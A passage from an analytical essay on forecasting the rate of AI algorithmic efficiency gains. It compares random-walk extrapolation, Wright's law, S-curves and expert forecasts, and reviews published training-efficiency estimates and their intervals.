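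Confidence in the estimate also rests on its 6,391 forecasts, but that number overstates the evidence. Milk supplies a fifth of the forecasts, and milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together supply more than half. The forecasts for each of these technologies also overlap heavily. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively, which is reassuring, but the effective sample size is closer to 53 than to 6,391.

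Pooled calibration can also hide large differences between technologies. If the 90% intervals contain the outcome 98% of the time for half of the technologies and 82% for the other half, the pooled rate is still 90%. Something like this is probably happening. If a technology's shocks are independent and both the record and the horizon are long, setting θ to 0.63 makes its intervals about 1.4 times too wide, so a 90% interval contains the outcome about 98% of the time. For the pooled rate to be 90%, other technologies must have intervals that are too narrow. More autocorrelation can't be the reason, because raising θ from 0.63 to its maximum of 1 widens the intervals by only 3%. The narrow intervals would have to belong to technologies whose improvement rate changed.

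A forecaster with a new technology does not know which group it belongs to. The 90% is how often the method worked across a varied collection of technologies, so it can be read as a probability for AI only if AI looks like a typical member of that collection.

The formula with autocorrelation is rough for records of fewer than about 15 yearly changes, so for windows of five Farmer and Lafond compared the size of the real errors with simulations of the model instead, and found that they agreed. Putting five yearly changes into the formula gives a somewhat narrower interval than the simulations that matched the real errors.

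### The 13 technologies they left out

To stay in the sample, a series had to show improvement at the 10% significance level in a t-test on all its yearly changes. Thirteen failed: gas ranges, carbon disulfide, Brazilian ethanol, cane sugar, gas-turbine power, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, US corn, gas pipelines, petrol, one of two magnesium series, crude oil and nuclear electricity. Some had no trend. Nuclear electricity became more expensive by about 14% a year on average. Brazilian ethanol got cheaper by 5% a year, faster than milk or Danish wind turbines, but its yearly changes were too erratic to pass the test.

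That test uses data from later years, so a forecaster partway through any of these records could not have run it. This makes the hindcast less realistic than it looks.

The damage may be smaller than it first appears, because in the random-walk model the size of the error depends on the volatility, the record length and the horizon, not on the improvement rate. Leaving out a technology that was always flat should therefore make no difference. The harm comes from leaving out technologies that improved for a while and then stalled or reversed. Forecasts made while they were improving would have been far too optimistic, and those are the errors that an AI forecaster should worry about most. Including these technologies would probably make the slower-than-forecast progress at long horizons more pronounced, and might raise the value of θ needed to match the errors.

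Farmer and Lafond's checks do not settle this, because none of them put the 13 excluded technologies back. They randomly removed about half of the technologies 10,000 times, and the errors still grew with the horizon in the same way, but every draw came from the 53 that had already passed. Extending the maximum horizon from 20 years to 73 also changed little, though every forecast beyond 34 years is for milk.

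Selection also happened earlier, when technologies entered the database, and this is harder to correct. The database holds price series that someone thought worth recording for years, and a technology that failed in its third year rarely leaves one. The choice to forecast AI efficiency is biased in a similar way, because people became interested in extending the record after it had turned out to be steep. The hindcast avoids this bias in when to forecast, because it made forecasts from every possible year of each series, whether the preceding five years had been good or bad.

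### Tests since 2015

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcast on 51 products and technologies, again with windows of five changes and simulated datasets. They mainly tested forecasts based on cumulative production, but kept the assumption that shocks accumulate, and concluded that the intervals work reasonably well. They generally found no sign that costs return to a fixed relationship with production after a shock. These results support the choice of model, but the replication is weak because Lafond and Farmer worked on both papers and the technologies overlap heavily. Any quirk in the original sample would probably carry over.

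By late 2026, researchers had tested constant exponential improvement on only about 60 technologies, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* They consider it one of the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs. They also call for better out-of-sample testing, because many past forecasts in the field fitted the history too closely and turned out wrong. Lafond's 2025 review also ends by describing work in progress and an agenda for further research.

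Later prices provide a small test of the solar forecast that Farmer and Lafond published in 2015. Their last price was $0.82 per watt in 2013. With an improvement rate of 0.10, a volatility of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and θ = 0.63, their formula gives a median of $0.30 per watt for 2023 and a 90% prediction interval from about $0.09 to $1.00, all in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, which is roughly $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars after removing about 11% inflation.

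The price of solar modules therefore ended up a little over a fifth below the median forecast, well inside the interval. The miss is about a third of the standard deviation that the formula predicts. The narrower interval with θ = 0 would also have contained the price, so the result is weak evidence on whether 0.63 is the right value. It does show that a well-tested interval can be wide even with 33 years of data on a technology that had improved at a fairly steady pace. Ten years ahead, the 90% range ran from a ninefold fall in price to a rise of about a fifth.

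## Whether production data, S-curves or experts forecast better

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast used only past prices. Production volumes, adoption figures or expert opinion might narrow its wide range. In tests against past outcomes, production figures made cost forecasts only slightly more accurate, even when the forecasts used the true future production. S-curves forecast adoption well, but that is a different quantity from cost. Experts gave narrower ranges than statistical models did, and outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges more often. For a short AI record, extrapolating over time remains the best choice, largely because each alternative needs data that AI forecasters don't have.

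### Production data

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, from a study of aircraft manufacturing, that unit cost falls by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. In logarithms, Wright's law is

y(t) = y(0) + ω × x(t)

where y is the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is a negative number. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplied the price by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23%. Extrapolation over time, which this literature calls Moore's law, ignores how much anyone makes.

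In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) hindcast the two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with extrapolation over time close behind. The gap between them appeared at long horizons and was of borderline statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

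Extra variables tended to make forecasts worse. William Nordhaus's formula, which combines time with cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the statistical comparison. A formula with both annual and cumulative production forecast poorly at long horizons, which they attributed to its extra parameter. An AI forecaster who adds research spending to a time trend risks the same problem, with far fewer yearly values to fit.

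Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past values, so a forecast could start away from the latest price. Lafond and colleagues used yearly changes, so both methods start from the latest cost. They also gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, but it did only slightly better, at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A real forecaster would also have to forecast production, and the added error could easily erase that small lead.

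### Why steady growth hides the difference

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 why the two laws agree so often. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, then x rises by r every year, and Wright's law makes the logarithm of cost fall by a constant amount every year:

g = −ω × r

For solar modules, the production growth rate r was 0.318. Multiplying it by 0.38 gives 0.121, which matches the improvement rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The two forecasts agree as long as production keeps growing at 0.318.

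Wright's law and extrapolation over time give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, Wright's law would predict that prices fall half as fast, leaving modules at 55% of today's price after ten years, while extrapolation over time would still predict 30%. Past data could show which law is right only if it included enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues' database did not.

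Cumulative production is also smoother than annual production, because one unusual year changes a running total only a little. Lafond and colleagues derived that the volatility of cumulative production is approximately that of annual production times √tanh(r/2), where r is the growth rate of production. At 10% annual growth, the multiplier is 0.22.

This smoothness limits what production data can add, because a forecaster can't estimate the effect of something that barely varies. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly growth in cumulative production, and σ the volatility of cost that remains after allowing for production. If future growth averages the same as past growth, then for Wright's law

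variance of the forecast error = σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × r²/(r² + s²)]

When s is zero, this has the same form as the formula for extrapolation over time. The error from misjudging the rate shrinks as s grows. The next table uses Lafond and colleagues' published estimates for five technologies.

| Technology | r | s | Rate-error term, relative to extrapolation over time | Volatility over time (K) | Volatility after allowing for production (σ) |
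| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formaldehyde | 0.085 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.122 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Solar modules | 0.318 | 0.133 | 0.85 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Laser diodes | 0.824 | 0.633 | 0.63 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.050 |

Uneven growth in wind-turbine production nearly halves the part of the forecast error that comes from misestimating the rate. But for both wind turbines and laser diodes, costs were slightly more volatile around Wright's law than around a time trend. In a five-year forecast from a five-year record, the two effects almost cancel for laser diodes and lower the squared error for wind turbines by about a tenth. Production data doesn't improve the forecast for formaldehyde or most of the other chemicals.

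### What would stand in for production in AI

Algorithms have no production volume, so a forecaster has to choose something else to count. For training efficiency, the closest match is probably research compute, the computation developers use for experiments, because they find better methods by running experiments. The number of tokens served (the words and word fragments that models process for customers) is more like ordinary production and might suit forecasts of the inference price.

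The forecast depends on what the forecaster counts as experience. Suppose compute needs halve every 8 months while research compute grows fourfold a year. Then ω is −1.04/1.39 = −0.75, and each doubling of cumulative research compute cuts the compute needed by about 40%. If the forecaster instead counts something that grows tenfold a year, ω is −0.45 and each doubling cuts it by 27%. Both versions fit the record equally well and give the same forecast until the growth of one quantity changes. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that defensible ways of modelling how experience accumulates gave materially different cost projections even at the same learning rate.

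AI's fast growth could make the effect of production easier to measure, because smoothing removes less of the yearly variation. At fourfold annual growth, the smoothing rule gives a multiplier of 0.77 rather than 0.22. But growth in research compute would still have to vary between roughly twofold and eightfold a year to reduce the rate-error term by 15%, as in the solar row.

Data for experience curves often leave out early production, but this hardly matters for AI. Lafond and colleagues estimated each technology's unrecorded production by assuming that it had grown at the same rate as the recorded production. With fourfold annual growth, total production before the first recorded year is only a third of that year's production.

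Causation is a bigger problem. Cheaper inference attracts more use, so the number of tokens served rises partly because the price fell, but fitting Wright's law would attribute the whole relationship to production. Lafond and colleagues list this among the effects they left out. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that companies had hardly begun to produce, and Magee and colleagues, who measured experience by yearly patent output. Where that output did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially over time, so they did not follow the experience curve.

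The forecaster must then forecast production too. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to space launch and projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The projection assumes that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010, and the study also tests the average growth rates over the past 10 and 30 years. An AI forecaster would have to make a similar guess about research compute, and AI developers don't routinely publish even the past totals.

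Wright's law can help answer conditional questions that extrapolation over time cannot, such as how much faster efficiency would improve if developers doubled their experiments. Its answers are reliable only to the extent that production causes the improvement.

### S-curves

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) distinguishes the spread of a product among its users from the improvement of the technology itself, two processes that forecasters sometimes merge. Adoption has to level off because a market has only so many buyers, but cost has no such built-in limit.

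Wagenvoort and colleagues tested S-curves on the adoption of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their Bertalanffy–Richards curve has an extra parameter that lets the slowdown differ in shape from the take-off. They set this parameter from regularities across all 120 technologies, so forecasters don't have to estimate it from each short record. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual adoption were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. The method also beat the popular alternatives.

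This is an impressive score, but forecasting a live technology is harder than the test suggests. The data include only technologies with a complete S-curve, so all of them had succeeded and then levelled off. Researchers can also calculate the 5% only afterwards, because it depends on the technology's final level. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know whether the use of AI has reached 5% or 50% of its final level.

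The interval also depends on the details of the method. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), includes a version of the same study. Its 90% interval for solar output in 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, compared with 18 to 290 in the paper, although the medians are close.

The matching data for AI would be adoption figures such as tokens served, so an S-curve fitted to them could supply the production forecast that Wright's law needs. Solar modules, with a Wright's law exponent ω of −0.38, give an idea of the error this would add. For them, a production forecast that is wrong by a factor of two changes the cost forecast by a factor of 1.3.

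### Whether a short record can reveal a ceiling on efficiency

Some forecasters fit S-curves to performance rather than adoption. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes such growth curves as a frequent choice. AI efficiency could also follow an S-curve, since the compute needed to reach a fixed score can't fall forever. But the limit is hard to identify before progress reaches it.

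Wagenvoort showed that standard fitting methods estimate ceilings too low and with high variance, and that the bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. An S-curve fitted to a few years of AI efficiency data would therefore tend to show a plateau just ahead whether or not one exists. Wagenvoort's correction simulates many artificial records, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and adjusts the estimate. It relies on the growth rate and the noise, which analysts can estimate fairly well from early data. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) makes the related point that, for market shares, analysts need data from beyond the curve's midpoint to determine how long a technology takes to spread.

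The algebra of the simplest S-curve, the logistic, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose efficiency follows

E(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

where C is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date at which efficiency reaches half the ceiling. Well before t₀ this is almost exactly C × e^(−k × t₀) × e^(k × t). The data then reveal k and the product C × e^(−k × t₀), but not C itself. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/k, which is 8 months when k is 1.04, leaves the early curve unchanged.

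The S-curve falls below a pure exponential by −ln(1 − f) on a logarithmic scale, where f is the share of its ceiling it has reached. The table uses k = 1.04.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from a pure exponential, in logarithms | Gain in the latest year | Gain over the next three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ceiling | 0 | 2.8× | 23× |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.7× | 11× |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.6× | 7× |
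| 30% | 0.36 | 2.3× | 3× |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.9× | 1.9× |

When efficiency has reached 30% of its ceiling, it grows 3-fold over the next three years instead of 23-fold, but the past year's gain is still 2.3-fold, down from 2.8-fold. With a yearly volatility of 0.36, as in the invented record, ordinary years range from about 2-fold to 4-fold, so a forecaster would see nothing unusual. Forecasters therefore can't detect the ceiling from the record in time to help. They would need an outside estimate, such as one based on the theoretical minimum computation for a task, which is hard to work out for a language benchmark.

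### Experts

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a structured forecast, usually a central value with a low and a high one. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared such forecasts with those of four statistical models, some based on deployment and some on time. They started the models at various past dates and checked every forecast against the costs observed in 2019, at most ten years later. The study covered nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary.

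The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower, which suggests that overconfidence explains at least some of their misses.

The test covered only six technologies, and they are far from independent trials because they shared the same decade of climate policy. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a co-author's research centre, reports that some expert ranges contained the outcome and that the researchers don't take the result as evidence that models do better than experts in most cases.

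Both experts and models underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, giving median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. A random walk treats each technology's shocks separately, so it doesn't show that forecasts for several technologies may all miss in the same direction.

Experts may do better when asked about a technology's design rather than its future cost. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then looked up the range of learning rates for past technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, 83% to 100% of the projected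 cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The geothermal study used the same method with eleven experts because new kinds of plant have too little deployment history for an experience curve.

Scoring AI experts in this way would require dated forecasts, each with a range and a precisely defined measure of efficiency, and then several years of outcomes. The design-rating method would also need a table linking software features to rates of improvement, because the existing table comes from energy hardware.

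### Rates from patents

Researchers have also tried to estimate improvement rates for technologies with no performance record. Lafond's review cites a 2020 paper by Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, *Estimating Technology Performance Improvement Rates by Mining Patent Data*. The general approach is to find patent features that are associated with faster improvement in technologies whose rates are known, then use those features to predict rates for other technologies.

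For AI, this could at most supply a second estimate of g. It would not provide the yearly volatility or the duration of shocks, and a prediction interval needs both. AI developers also publish many of their methods as papers or keep them secret, so patents may miss much of the activity. A patent-based estimate is most attractive when the record is very short. With three yearly changes and a volatility of 0.36, the estimate of g from the record has a standard error of about 0.21. A patent-based estimate would need a standard error not much larger than that to add much.

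### The choice for three to eleven years of AI data

Someone with three to eleven years of AI data should use a random walk with drift over time, with autocorrelated shocks. It requires only the efficiency record. Researchers have tested it on past data using records of five yearly changes, so the forecaster can use its known errors to set the width of the interval. Wright's law is the only rival with a comparable test on costs, and it would give nearly the same central forecast as long as AI inputs grow steadily.

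A forecaster with only three yearly changes does better to estimate volatility partly from other technologies or a longer AI record than to switch to an S-curve or a panel of experts. Switching is most tempting at three years, when the worked example's 90% interval reached a factor of 13 either way. An S-curve or expert panel could give a much narrower interval, but neither would add evidence about AI efficiency to justify the extra precision.

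A second forecast using Wright's law is worth making when the forecaster has reason to expect the growth of research compute to change. The difference between the two forecasts then measures how much the result depends on that growth continuing.

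## What the training-efficiency record consists of

Fitting a random walk with drift requires a series of yearly changes. For the training efficiency of language models, researchers have instead published average rates, which range from about 1.3× to 60× per year. The estimates hold different things fixed, cover different years and count different kinds of improvement. Most come with an interval, but nearly all of the intervals describe error in the average rate, and each leaves out some of that error.

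### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain by retraining well-known image classifiers from public code. Their result doesn't depend on a statistical model, but it applies to one accuracy level on one task. According to Ho and colleagues, they also made a similar comparison for translation, in which a Transformer (the 2017 network design behind almost all current language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. The compute needed for translation therefore halved every 6 months, compared with every 16 months for image classification.

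The direct method works less well for language models. In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one's score and got halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months for three reference models. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gave 11.7 and 16.6 months for two. The result depends on the reference model, and few later models both match its score and have a known training compute. So they set this method aside and fitted a statistical model to all their data.

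### Fitting one rate to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues gathered published scores on three standard collections of text, and tested 25 models themselves. The score is the loss (L), which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the number of adjustable parameters in the model (N) and the amount of training data (D):

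L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then let algorithms improve over time. In their model, a network published t years after the start date behaves as if it had N × e^(p × t) parameters and D × e^(d × t) data, where p and d are constant yearly rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls at the rate

g = p + d

Each of these rates is a ratio. The data rate, d, is the yearly improvement in the data term divided by β, which measures how strongly the loss responds to more data. The NeurIPS version gives 0.038 for the improvement and 0.030 for β, so d is 1.27. The parameter rate, p, is about −0.01. Together, d and p give g = 1.25 and a halving time of 6.6 months, close to the published median of 6.1 months.

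Because of the division, the result is sensitive to the 0.030, which has a standard error of 0.010. With a value of 0.020 the halving time would be 4.4 months, and with 0.040 it would be 8.9 months. Ho and colleagues explain that the data can't determine the value precisely because developers scaled up their models in the same years as they improved their algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

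They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. It predicts loss well, but that doesn't establish the rate of progress, because versions with different assumptions about progress predicted loss almost as well.

### Why the two published intervals differ

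The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same data, so something besides the confidence level must have changed. An appendix to the NeurIPS version gives both the old and new results as 95% intervals.

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
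| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 months, 95% | 2 to 22 months, 90% |
| Source of that interval | Preferred version of the formula | Many versions combined |
| Preferred version, median and 95% interval | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Many versions combined, median and 95% interval | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

Most of the widening comes from a change in which result the abstract quotes. The preprint already contained a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, but its abstract used the narrower one from the preferred version alone. Ho and colleagues also changed how they combined versions. The preprint pooled the ten best-predicting fits, which could include the same formula several times with different settings. The NeurIPS version takes one fit from each formula, so it better represents the disagreement between them. (The main text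 of the NeurIPS version labels its combined interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as 95%. The abstract and an appendix call it 90%, which agrees with the wider 95% interval in the table.)

Ho and colleagues also rechecked the data and corrected errors. The halving time in their preferred version fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which raises the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold. The new way of combining versions can't have caused this change, because it doesn't affect the preferred version. They point out that the change is well within their original uncertainty. Over a three-year forecast, though, the first rate gives a 20-fold gain and the second a 60-fold gain, from the same years of history.

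The wider interval describes the data better. It covers yearly gains from 1.4 times to about 130 times. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end but say they report it for transparency.

### What even the wider interval leaves out

Ho and colleagues calculated their intervals by refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the models, so the ends of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme fits on each side. A larger problem is that they resampled models and not years. If luck improved every model in a given year, that effect is in all 100 resamples and the interval doesn't reflect it.

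The dataset includes at most three models per paper because models from the same paper tend to resemble each other. A separate check estimated the correlation within papers at about 0.45 and gave a halving time of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9. That check assumes that models from different papers are uncorrelated, which rules out the industry-wide yearly shocks that matter most in a random walk.

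The result also depends on what counts as training data. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset. Some developers train on the same data many times, and four other ways of counting those repeats give median halving times between 1.7 and 5.8 months. The interval for one of these includes negative values, so under that definition the data don't show significant progress.

Changes in how models are tested could also look like algorithmic progress. Switching from whole words to word fragments can cut perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss) by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this switch could look like more than three years of progress. When they added a term for vocabulary size as a check, they estimated that efficiency doubles every 5.5 months, which suggests that the effect on the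 average rate is small.

The most important omission for a forecaster is year-to-year variation. Ho and colleagues fitted one constant rate to the whole period, so their results can't be used to estimate volatility. They also tested for a single change in the rate, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as its date. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but for the other dates the difference was usually small. They warn that the test has little power to detect a modest change.

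### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' rate describes an average model, but an algorithm may save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by experiment. (Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, so "Gundlach and colleagues" from here on means the experimental study.)

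In ablation experiments, researchers removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes to the Transformer since 2017 each cut compute by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped, so the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the main design before the Transformer, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better text processing and other changes brought the small-scale total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' rate.

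Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the loss, above some minimum that no model can beat, falls as C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and as C^(−b) for a Transformer, with b larger than a. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the saving is

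saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

This saving grows without limit as C grows, even if nobody improves either design. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute in leading training runs rises 4.1-fold a year and find that the saving rises 63% a year as a result. These rates imply an exponent of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 2.2 times larger.

They extended these curves to the compute of a 2023 model and added up the gains.

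| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data ("Chinchilla" scaling, 2022) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that save the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The improvements that work equally well at every scale make up roughly a tenth of the gain. The total, 3,360-fold, is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, small innovations they did not test or an error in the extrapolation could explain the gap. They convert their total to 2.1 times a year over 2012 to 2023, but over Ho and colleagues' nine years it would be 2.5 times a year.

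The figure of 352 is uncertain because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several factors of ten in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent sources still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that researchers have put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. For comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's saving at 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Their formula treats the Transformer's advantage as fixed, so any growth in that advantage is counted in the yearly trend.

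Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that the measured rate depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. For a series of ever larger Transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word, efficiency rises 63% a year measured against LSTMs but 0% a year measured against ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Both figures are correct, but forecasters can't directly use the rate measured against LSTMs to estimate how much less compute next year's developers will need than today's. That rate would also fall if developers stopped scaling up.

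### Rates from capability scores and task lengths

Next-word prediction is a narrow test of a modern AI system. Developers now do much of their work after the main training run, teaching models to follow instructions and reason at length, and the loss barely reflects that work. Two later estimates use broader measures of performance.

The authors of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* started from the common capability scale that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They modelled a system's capability as

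capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k they needed models built with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all of them from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing one by the other gives g = 1.77, or about 6 times a year.

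The first two families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. The published range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of LLaMA 2's interval to the top of LLaMA 3.1's. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The calculation assumes that k is the same for old and new algorithms, so it leaves out the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found.

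Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizons from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon responds in the same way to more compute and to better algorithms:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

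Their estimate of γ is about 0.454. METR's horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which is a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logs. Dividing by 0.454 gives a combined growth rate of 2.62 for compute and algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues put the algorithmic part at 1.265, or a 3.5-fold improvement each year, which leaves about 1.35 for compute.

Small errors in γ have large effects here too. A γ of 0.40 would give a 5.0-fold gain per year, and 0.50 would give 2.8-fold. Their 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614 in natural-log units, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold per year. The interval includes the statistical error in γ, but they estimated γ from just two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and advise caution about applying it to other families.

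Both calculations use Llama 3.1, which is an awkward family to rely on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its low return to compute as suspicious but does not explain it. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same data, as Whitfill and colleagues note, so the larger models had more parameters but no more text, which is an inefficient use of extra compute. When they adjusted for this, the relationship between compute and horizon fitted better.

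### Catching up and moving the frontier

The fastest estimate in the record, MIRI's 16 to 60 times a year, measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after one developer first reaches it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to observe because nobody has done an enormous training run with 2012 methods.

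Catch-up can be faster because followers learn from leaders. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and they know that the target is reachable. These gains are relevant to how soon a smaller company could build today's best model, but they are less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

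MIRI used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Intelligence Index, the firm Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it listed the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The 60 is a weighted average of the slopes (57 before rounding), and the 16 is their median. So "16 to 60" gives two summaries of the same slopes and is not a confidence interval.

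The slopes vary far more. Among the scores that MIRI gave any weight, they range from 9× to 30,000× per year. The 30,000× slope comes from less than seven months of data. The first model to reach that score was Grok 3, which its developer trained with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithms to have improved that much. Dropping Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×. Epoch AI tried a similar direct comparison, got a median of about 10× per year with a range of 2× to 400×, and called the method quite unreliable.

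All of MIRI's data come from March 2023 to September 2025, which gives about two yearly changes. The slopes also share models, with GPT-4 as the starting point for four of the scores.

MIRI then made a testable forecast of a 20-fold catch-up gain over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 training operations, and MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23. A critic who considered the method unreliable forecast 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold gain, with a range equivalent to gains of 4 to 63. The two forecasts are close despite the disagreement about method. Both ranges are judgements, but they are the only prediction intervals in the record.

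### Whether agreement near three times a year means anything

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and colleagues' 8 months, Dario Amodei's guess of 4 times a year and the 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress* are estimates of three different things that happen to have similar values. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, explains each figure separately.

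In discussing Ho and colleagues' figure, he relies on Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes until 2025, while its advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold because they used more compute. He argues that the method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over a period when the algorithms did not change.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, its engineers may work hard to bring it back to 60%. Treating that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain while also counting all the new chips as extra compute counts the same capacity twice. The figure from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it.

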